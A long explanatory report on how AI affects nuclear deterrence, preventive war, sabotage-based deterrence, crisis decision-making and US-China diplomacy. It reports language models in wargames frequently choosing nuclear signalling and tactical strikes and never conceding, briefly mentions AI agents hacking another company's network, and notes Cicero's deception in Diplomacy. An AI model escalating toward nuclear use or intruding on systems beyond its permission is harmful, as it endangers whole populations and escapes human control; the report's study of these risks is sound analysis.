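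The tenfold saving might not be enough for missile defence anyway. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend more than the attacker. A tenfold fall in the interceptor's price would only make the two costs equal. To show how AI could give the defender the cost advantage, he lowers the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000.

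Interceptors in orbit have a further disadvantage, because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 of them. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and far fewer of the faster modern ones. They would be useful only after a first strike had already destroyed nearly all of the opponent's nuclear forces.

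### Where the two sides disagree

Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold mainly because they think defenders can keep up. A country does not need advanced AI to build decoys or hide trucks in tunnels, and it has a strong incentive to do both. Pimpale expects such measures to work only for a while, because a country with much better AI could counter them faster than its rival could invent new ones. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly AI can be turned into working weapons and how quickly a threatened state can adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that there could be dangerous periods if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months.

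AI may advance faster than Pimpale assumed. He expected that in the early 2030s systems would complete tasks lasting several days, and the public models in METR's November 2026 results can already complete some tasks of that length, though he assumed greater reliability. Factories and rocket launches may not speed up as much. An attacker could secretly use AI to learn more from the intelligence it already collects, but Russia and China would notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and have years to respond. Pimpale suggests disguising the weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space, but admits that a single spy could ruin the plan.

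Fearon and Pimpale also differ on how much certainty a leader would want. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate the odds of success for an operation with thousands of untested steps. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any possible computer, a claim that Winter-Levy hesitates to endorse. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling a president, who would have to stake American cities on the answer, that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

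History gives the sceptics some support. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. From the 1960s to the 1980s it often tracked Soviet submarines well, and in 1983 a secret study suggested that a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. No president ordered an attack. But these few cases involve one democracy, and a government that cared less about its own people might accept worse odds. American planners have also long thought it worth reducing the damage from a nuclear war even if they could not prevent all of it. On that view, losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, so a strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal would have some value.

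A successful strike on Russia, China or the United States by the mid-2030s therefore seems unlikely. It would need a large lead in AI, much cheaper production, a rival that failed to react and a leader willing to gamble. Smaller nuclear powers are more exposed, since an attacker would have fewer weapons to find and fewer missiles to intercept.

Preserving deterrence also creates risks. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers launch. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states that doubt their second-strike capability to be more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

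### War over an expected advantage

A government might start a war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that it rates being dominated by its rival as a loss of 100 and a war now as a loss of 40. If it sees a 30% chance that the rival's AI project will lead to domination, waiting has an expected loss of 30, so it waits. If it comes to believe that the chance is 50%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 50, so it attacks, even if the rival's AI has not changed.

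Rendall and colleagues point out that states have fought preventive wars for this reason before, and that AI makes it harder to judge who is ahead. Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI are often misleading, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions and both expect to win. One may also enter a confrontation unaware that the other has already hacked its systems. Governments had better evidence about the atomic bomb. As the Modern War Institute article recounts, American and British aircraft caught radioactive dust from the first Soviet test on paper filters, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. Nothing similar would reveal that a data centre had produced a superintelligence.

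Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and sabotage might not stop a rival's project. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, which would make a war far more destructive. If the government in the example rated a nuclear war as a loss of 90, it would attack only if it thought domination more than 90% likely. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a source of dispute between China and the United States.

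If belief in a winner-takes-all race makes war tempting, governments could try to weaken that belief. Fearon's chapter is partly an attempt to do this, since a country that trusts its deterrent has less reason to panic about coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making a country's AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

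### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (formerly Google's chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief), proposes almost the opposite. Under its scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the great powers would leave their AI projects open to sabotage. Each would watch the others and threaten to disrupt any project that seemed about to produce superintelligence. The sabotage would escalate in steps, so that a rival had warning before anyone took more drastic action. The paper's clearest case for a state to act is a fully automated cycle of AI designing better AI.

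*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such sabotage is feasible today because leading projects depend on huge, hot data centres that are hard to bury and on a fragile chip supply, and the companies involved have lax security. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that the saboteur acts before the danger arrives instead of retaliating afterwards. It is meant to hold for some years, until governments can agree on inspections.

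The main objection is that a rival may not believe the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious time to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raise similar doubts about whether a state could tell that a rival had crossed the line. A government that expects sabotage may also race anyway, since at worst it would lose a project it would otherwise have had to give up.

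Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how large a cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. This comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because a blackout is obvious, while research inside a company can pass a dangerous point without outsiders noticing. Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be in the early stages of improving itself, since software agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. If this automation increases gradually, it will be hard to tell when a rival crossed the line.

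Hendrycks and Khoja's better reply is that states would be tempted to sabotage each other with or without MAIM, so discussing the limits beforehand is safer. This is a good argument for talks and inspections, but a weaker one for relying on the threat of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always a chance someone hasn't heard the message. It also acknowledges that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of escalation too.

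### AI and conventional strength

The evidence from recent wars concerns conventional fighting and points to a real but limited advantage for early adopters. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine slow Russia's advance. People steered many of those drones remotely, so these wars mainly show what cheap surveillance and accurate fire can do, and AI would make both cheaper and faster.

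Fearon guesses that this will favour defenders once both sides have it, because an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory and better sensors make that more dangerous. Ukraine fits this pattern better than Nagorno-Karabakh, where the attacker won. Taiwan might be another exception, because China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the region at the start of an invasion. Hiding has also improved, and both armies in Ukraine use many decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors.

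AI also makes it easier to break into an opponent's military computers. Fearon thinks this could slightly favor peace if both sides can do it, because a general who can't be sure the equipment will work has a reason not to start a war. If only one side can do it, that side could gain a large advantage, at least briefly.

In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields where Russia kept long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons had struck part of a nuclear power's arsenal, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. Cheap weapons can therefore damage a small part of a nuclear force, but Ukraine's attack came nowhere near disarming Russia.

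The country that invents the best AI may not gain the most from it on the battlefield. After designing an excellent drone swarm, a country still has to fund it, manufacture it, train people to use it, and make thousands of small decisions along the way. Superior technology also does not guarantee political success, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

### Who could set terms

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a country that leads in AI could gain a lot of power without defeating anyone's nuclear deterrent. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on allies or on the leader's restraint. Among the nuclear powers, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects China to stay secure because it has a strong AI industry of its own. It expects Russia, which lacks one, to decline economically until it is vulnerable to political collapse, and the smaller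 nuclear states to become dependent on the AI leaders. North Korea is evidence against part of this forecast, since decades of poverty have not made its government give way. However, its reliance on Chinese food and coal gives Beijing some influence.

A state with a decisive strategic advantage could settle arguments that now last for decades by ordering others to close dangerous laboratories, cut emissions or give up their nuclear weapons, and punishing those that refused. Someone who thinks the world is failing to manage these dangers might welcome that. But the state could also exempt itself from every rule or leave poorer countries to cope with climate change alone, and nobody could make it reconsider. Fearon doubts that any safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with unlimited powers of this kind.

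The leading country would have much less reason to bargain long before its advantage was complete. Pimpale observes that arms-control treaties have worked when both sides gave something up, and that a country about to pull ahead has little to gain from a limit on satellites or interceptors. The leading country would still have reasons to cooperate on some dangers. A pandemic that began in a weak country could reach a strong one, and Fearon thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping AI-designed weapons away from terrorists.

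Countries that were falling behind would have new reasons to refuse inspections. Inspectors who visit a laboratory or missile base learn where it is, and a government that fears a disarming strike will want to keep that secret. It might also build more warheads or look for another way to threaten its rival. Pimpale's longer study considers biological weapons as one possible substitute for a failing nuclear deterrent. A state that built them would increase everyone's risk of a pandemic, including its own.

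## Does AI make nuclear crises more or less dangerous?

Even if no state could use AI to disarm another, a nuclear war could start by mistake. In a crisis, AI might prevent such a mistake by giving leaders more time and better information, or cause one by giving them false information that they trust. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) finds plausible arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them, because militaries have barely begun to use modern AI in their nuclear systems. AI's likely effects are easier to judge one step at a time, from the first warning to the order to fire. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) traces these steps through the American command system during an imagined Russian attack.

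### Warning

American satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars then detect the missiles themselves. The system relies on different, independent sensors to confirm each other, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Software has helped to distinguish missiles from background clutter since the Cold War. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) thinks AI could improve how today's semi-automated systems process and verify what they detect. For example, it might recognise that a suspicious signal is only space debris or reflected sunlight.

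But no missile attacks of this kind have happened, so developers would have to train the software largely on simulated ones. An enemy might also hack it or feed it false signals. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly decided it was a malfunction and told his superiors so. Horowitz worries that a military with better software might employ fewer people like Petrov, or that an officer in his position might trust the software.

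This second worry has experimental support. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its bad advice even when other indicators, which were always correct, contradicted it.

Even excellent software would produce mostly false alarms in peacetime, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and that a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, still only about 9% of alarms would be real. But if a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand,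 about 91% of the original system's alarms would be real. A false alarm would be so dangerous then because officers would have good reason to believe it.

Two independent systems of this quality would both raise a false alarm on the same day only about once in 270,000 years. That protection could largely disappear if a single AI program combined their data, because one flaw in the program, or one successful deception, could make both systems appear to agree. AI that checks an alarm separately is therefore much safer than AI that merges every source into one verdict.

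### Assessment

If a warning looks serious, officers connect the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders in a series of conferences. Missiles from another continent might leave them 15 to 30 minutes, and those from a nearby submarine only a few. Hays and Horowitz think faster analysis could leave more of that time for discussion, and Horowitz adds that people reason more carefully when less rushed.

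Some of the time gained here could be lost if AI also speeds up conventional war. A government may then fear that it will be defeated, or that an attack will kill its leaders, before it can decide what to do. It might therefore plan to launch its nuclear weapons as soon as it detects an attack.

Leaders also need to judge what the other side intends. A country that sends its missile trucks out of their garrisons may be preparing to attack or trying to protect the trucks from an attack. AI might help leaders tell which by comparing the move with intercepted messages and past exercises, and evidence that no attack was planned could end a crisis. But an enemy planning an attack would have reason to disguise its preparations as an exercise. Hays's imagined crisis begins with months of cyberattacks, including attempts to corrupt the data used to train AI. He also warns that allies who share data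 could pass errors on to one another.

### Options, decision and orders

The president chooses from prepared strike plans or from versions that planners adapt to the crisis. AI could help planners predict an opponent's reactions and find less obvious options. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that commanders under pressure will instead get an algorithm's list of options that leaves out creative solutions. Whoever writes the list has a lot of influence, because a president with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to think of an option that isn't on it.

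Waiting would often be the safest choice. A president who is confident that enough weapons would survive an attack can wait for the first explosion before retaliating, which makes a false alarm far less harmful. The United States keeps secret whether it would wait.

If the president orders a strike, the order goes out as a short encrypted message by several routes. AI could send the message around jammed or damaged links and help detect forgeries, though corrupted software could also interfere with the order. Two people have to confirm an order, and most American weapons have electronic locks that open only with the right codes. Hays points out that the locks are meant to slow the process so that people have a last chance to notice a mistake. Software that sped up this step could make it less safe.

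### Crises between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, tested what AI models do when they play the leaders themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The models led two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, in crises such as a dispute over resources or a fear that the other side was about to strike.

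On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Neither saw the other's choice beforehand. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each a score, with 125 for nuclear signalling (such as threatening moves with nuclear forces), 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons on the battlefield, 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Sometimes an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and its opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

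At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both did in 95% of them. Tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95% of games, and threats of strategic attack in 76%.

| Share of games in which each model reached a level | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
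| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates GPT-5.2's tendency to start an all-out war. The model reached that level twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser nuclear action, which an accident then escalated. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

No model made a concession, though eight of the options allowed one. After nuclear threats or attacks, opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

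Deadlines seemed to matter a lot, especially for GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Its median highest score per game rose from 175 to 900. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

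In one of the games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes that it said would be limited to military targets, and an accident turned this into all-out war. Gemini's prediction was reasonable given GPT-5.2's record, and an AI adviser that had studied a real leader's past behaviour could make the same mistake, since leaders may act differently when they are about to lose.

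The rates of nuclear use are weaker evidence of what AI would do with real weapons, because a model that played the game well would look reckless. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so a model could win by using nuclear weapons. The prompts also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

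Models used nuclear weapons much less often when they answered a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Half of the scenarios were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to the text. They gave each model every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

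The escalation options were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

Part of the gap between this and Payne's 95% comes from counting games instead of choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 32 choices across the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include nuclear use. The rest probably comes from facing an opponent that escalates, under rules that reward escalation.

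The benchmark had no deadlines, but some versions added pressure with sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1, and had no clear effect on the other five models. Which country the model was advising mattered more. On average, models gave nuclear answers 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

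The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt, which is the more troubling result for anyone who wants an AI adviser. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these prompts, a model gave a nuclear answer on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Consistency did not guarantee caution either, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

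### From games to governments

Neither test included human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more careful. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison by giving language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis, with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. Payne adds that the models failed to reflect meaningful differences between the kinds of opponent they faced. Those models are now at least two years old, so the result is stronger evidence that models can differ from experts than it is of how today's models would compare with them.

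Such tests help find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. They have shown that a model can be restrained in one setting and aggressive in another, and that asking it once is not enough to know what it will recommend. An official could ask several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that the question is hard.

But the tests can't show how likely a government is to start a nuclear war. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and a government that used one would probably use it as an adviser. Its officials could question the advice, ask for more information or call the other side. A military system would also have its own instructions and secret data, so it might behave differently from the public model it was built on.

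Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain the American and Soviet leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that an AI model might lack anything similar. Payne also considers the possibility that human restraint is weaker than it looks because no crisis has yet tested it enough. To measure the effect of an AI adviser, researchers would have to give some officials AI advice in a simulated crisis and compare their decisions with those of officials who had none. Jensen and colleagues recommend research of this kind.

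### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. America, Britain and France made the commitment in a joint paper in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in November 2024.

The American version covers more than the decision to launch. In March 2025, the general in charge of the country's nuclear forces told the Senate that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. In principle, that includes the warning and the list of options. But he didn't specify how much the human has to do. An officer who spends ten seconds approving an AI-written summary is arguably in the loop. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that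 governments share no definition of "in the loop" or "human control".

A promise to keep humans in control of only the launch decision would not cover most of what happens in a nuclear crisis. If Petrov had passed on the false alarm in 1983 and Soviet leaders had ordered an attack, humans would have made every decision, but the attack would still have been a response to a false alarm. The promise also would not stop an AI-guided conventional weapon from hitting a nuclear base and provoking retaliation, which is another danger Kimball raises.

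Compliance would also be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but a government could change the software in a command centre overnight. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, therefore suggests that states limit themselves without waiting for a verifiable treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems*, wants every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards with AI in mind. Kimball calls for independent audits and automatic barriers that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use, and urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to open talks on the subject at their September 2026 summit.

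Kimball also wants states to give up plans to launch a quick counterattack. This may be the most valuable of these measures, because it would help whether a false alarm came from AI, an older computer or a tired officer. It would be hardest to accept for a government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack.

Some governments may also see an advantage in giving up human control, because a threat to retaliate is easier to believe if nobody can back down at the last moment. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that automation could make nuclear threats more effective for similar reasons, and Payne describes survey experiments by the same researchers that support this. But nobody could then stop the retaliation if the warning of an attack turned out to be false.

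### Will governments be careful?

Horowitz sets out the case that unreliable AI will make governments more cautious, whereas people who expect AI to make nuclear war more likely often assume that governments will trust it anyway. Militaries want their weapons to work and test them heavily, and leaders want to keep the choice of whether to escalate. When the US Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear forces said he liked having a "man in the loop", and the air force decided against an uncrewed nuclear-armed version.

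This argument is convincing for the launch itself, where everyone knows an error would be disastrous, but weaker for the steps before it. A staff officer who asks a language model to summarise intelligence may not think of the model as part of a nuclear system, and perhaps no one will test it as one. Language models are already entering ordinary defence work, so AI could influence a nuclear decision without any government deciding that it should.

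Some governments also have more reason than others to risk automating their nuclear forces. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted because their forces are more vulnerable. Dictators who distrust their soldiers may want weapons that need fewer of them. Russia is already departing from the general pattern of caution by developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo.

Too much caution about AI can also be dangerous. If AI becomes good at recognising false alarms, an officer who ignores it may pass one on to a frightened leader. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about the right amount. He and Lauren Kahn found that overconfidence was greatest among people with only a little knowledge and experience of AI. Training could therefore help, particularly if watch officers practised with warning systems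 that were sometimes wrong.

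## How does AI change diplomacy on other global problems?

Governments that negotiate over nuclear arsenals, carbon emissions and disease outbreaks are also competing over AI. That competition can undermine their talks on these other problems, or give them something to trade. AI may also change how negotiators work, for example by helping them check whether a country is keeping its promises or by drafting a compromise.

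### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own summary of the results. AI is seventh on the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which will next meet in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' texts. The American one differs mainly in calling AI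 "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it.

These are the firmest commitments of the year, but they oblige the two governments only to talk and set up the channel. Neither government promised to limit what its companies build or what its army uses.

The channel could still be valuable. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. If an American company's agents hacked a Chinese network the way OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack by the American government. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel would also help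 only if the other side answered. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced mostly spoken statements. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails but did not describe them. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control at all times, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

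The most specific claim came from Bessent the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The first condition would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. Either would go further than the 2024 pledge by Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no military agreement, and neither side has explained how one would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). For now, it is safest to treat Bessent's claim as one official's description of a conversation.

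Even so, the American position seems to have moved. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve his country's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that he saw value in the September meeting's plans for officials and soldiers to keep talking, which he thought could make stability less dependent on the two leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

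### How disputes over AI could affect other bargains

Negotiators link issues when they make a deal on one depend on a deal on another. This can produce agreements that would be impossible separately. Suppose Washington would lose a little by relaxing its controls on chip exports, and Beijing would lose a little by accepting limits on its warheads. Neither would have reason to make its concession alone, but both might accept a trade if each valued the other's concession more than its own loss.

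| Invented gains and losses | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| America relaxes chip controls | −3 | +5 |
| China limits its warheads | +6 | −4 |
| Both together | +3 | +1 |

Neither government would make its concession for nothing, but both gain from the package. Suppose American leaders come to believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world. They might then count relaxing the controls as a loss of 8 instead of 3, and the same package would leave them 2 worse off. China would have to add something to the offer that American leaders valued at more than 2.

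Linkage can also destroy a deal that would have succeeded alone. An agreement to share data on new viruses might be worth 1 to each side. If China refused to sign it unless America also relaxed the chip controls, America would lose 2 overall and reject both. Disputes over copied models could have the same effect. American companies want to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones, and a government that prioritized this complaint might withhold cooperation on another issue until the complaint was resolved.

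There is good evidence that technology controls are already part of wider bargains. In the trade deal of November 2025, China promised to halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, remove export controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In return, among other things, the United States delayed a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms, as Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported. A concession on technology thus helped secure cooperation on a drug that has killed tens of thousands of Americans a year. The cooperation seems to have lasted, since the White House welcomed Chinese controls on two more fentanyl chemicals in September 2026.

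China also has reason to use its wider relationship with the United States to protect its technology industry. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's talk of "strategic stability" partly as an attempt to prevent new tariffs and export controls.

There is much weaker evidence that disputes over AI have blocked cooperation on other dangers. China has broken off such cooperation over Taiwan. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island, and suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to it. But Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks in November 2022, five weeks after the United States imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips. The timing suggests that chips matter less to Beijing than Taiwan does.

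Similarly, a dispute over AI chips did not stop the talks in Shenzhen. Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the summit, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente. Xi still met Trump for an hour, and on the same day the two leaders discussed nuclear arms with Vladimir Putin. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) described that meeting as either a possible turning point in history or a quickly forgotten photo opportunity. The chip dispute may have reduced what the leaders were willing to offer, but that would be much harder to detect. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), thought farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that an easy deal could build trust for harder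 ones.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue that export controls and the zero-sum thinking behind them make countries less willing to cooperate on AI safety. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect, and showing that it extends to cooperation on climate or disease would take further evidence. Other causes of weak cooperation are easier to find. Kimball complained in September that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February. China had already refused for years to join such negotiations, arguing that its arsenal was much smaller. The United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026 for reasons that had little to do with AI.

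The hopeful argument is no better tested. In *Governing AI before it governs us*, Jia and Wang (2026) suggest that America and China start with technical safety standards, as countries did in civil aviation, and expect the resulting trust to help with other global problems. It might, but officials who trust each other on model testing can still distrust each other on nuclear warheads.

A more immediate problem is that the AI dialogue began inside the trade consultations. This gives it regular meetings and senior officials but also exposes it to trade disputes unrelated to safety. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. Bessent has tried to keep at least the understanding on military AI separate from trade, insisting that it has nothing to do with competition.

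### Monitoring treaties and predicting opponents

Rendall and colleagues expect that AI as capable as people could promote cooperation by providing information and monitoring arms-control agreements. Simpler AI can already help with monitoring. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of sensors to detect secret explosions, and software has to work out which tremors recorded at different stations came from the same event. Arora, Russell and colleagues built a program that calculated the most likely set of events worldwide from all the readings at once (*Global Seismic Monitoring as Probabilistic Inference*, 2010). It was more accurate than the software then in use and found events that human analysts had missed.

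Newer systems could apply the same idea to satellite images, customs records and shipping data together, but they can't analyse what no sensor has recorded. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in several countries, while a warhead in a bunker or a virus in a freezer is hard to detect from outside. A treaty covering these would still need inspectors, and better software won't necessarily persuade a country that refuses inspectors today to admit them.

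AI could also help negotiators work out what the other side wants. The best-known test used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players make and break alliances by private message. In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran about two dozen games to find out why Cicero won. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), they concluded that it relied on excellent strategy and was still weak at persuasion and deception, which makes its wins weaker evidence that AI can negotiate than they first seemed.

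Language models have improved a lot since Cicero, so its clumsy messages are little evidence of what AI can do now. The bigger difference between the game and real diplomacy is that all Diplomacy players have the same known goal, to capture supply centres. A real negotiator may not know whether a rival government cares most about its economy, its reputation or its leader's survival, and the rival's own ministers may disagree about this.

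### Drafting compromises

In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could write a statement that a divided group would accept. Their study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had 5,734 participants in Britain. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

In small groups, the participants each wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The participants then criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it.

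For comparison, one member of each group also wrote statements as a human mediator. The others preferred the AI's version to the human's 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the AI's statements higher for clarity and fairness. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points over the process, and the revised statements took account of minority objections as well as the majority's view. The team found similar convergence in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

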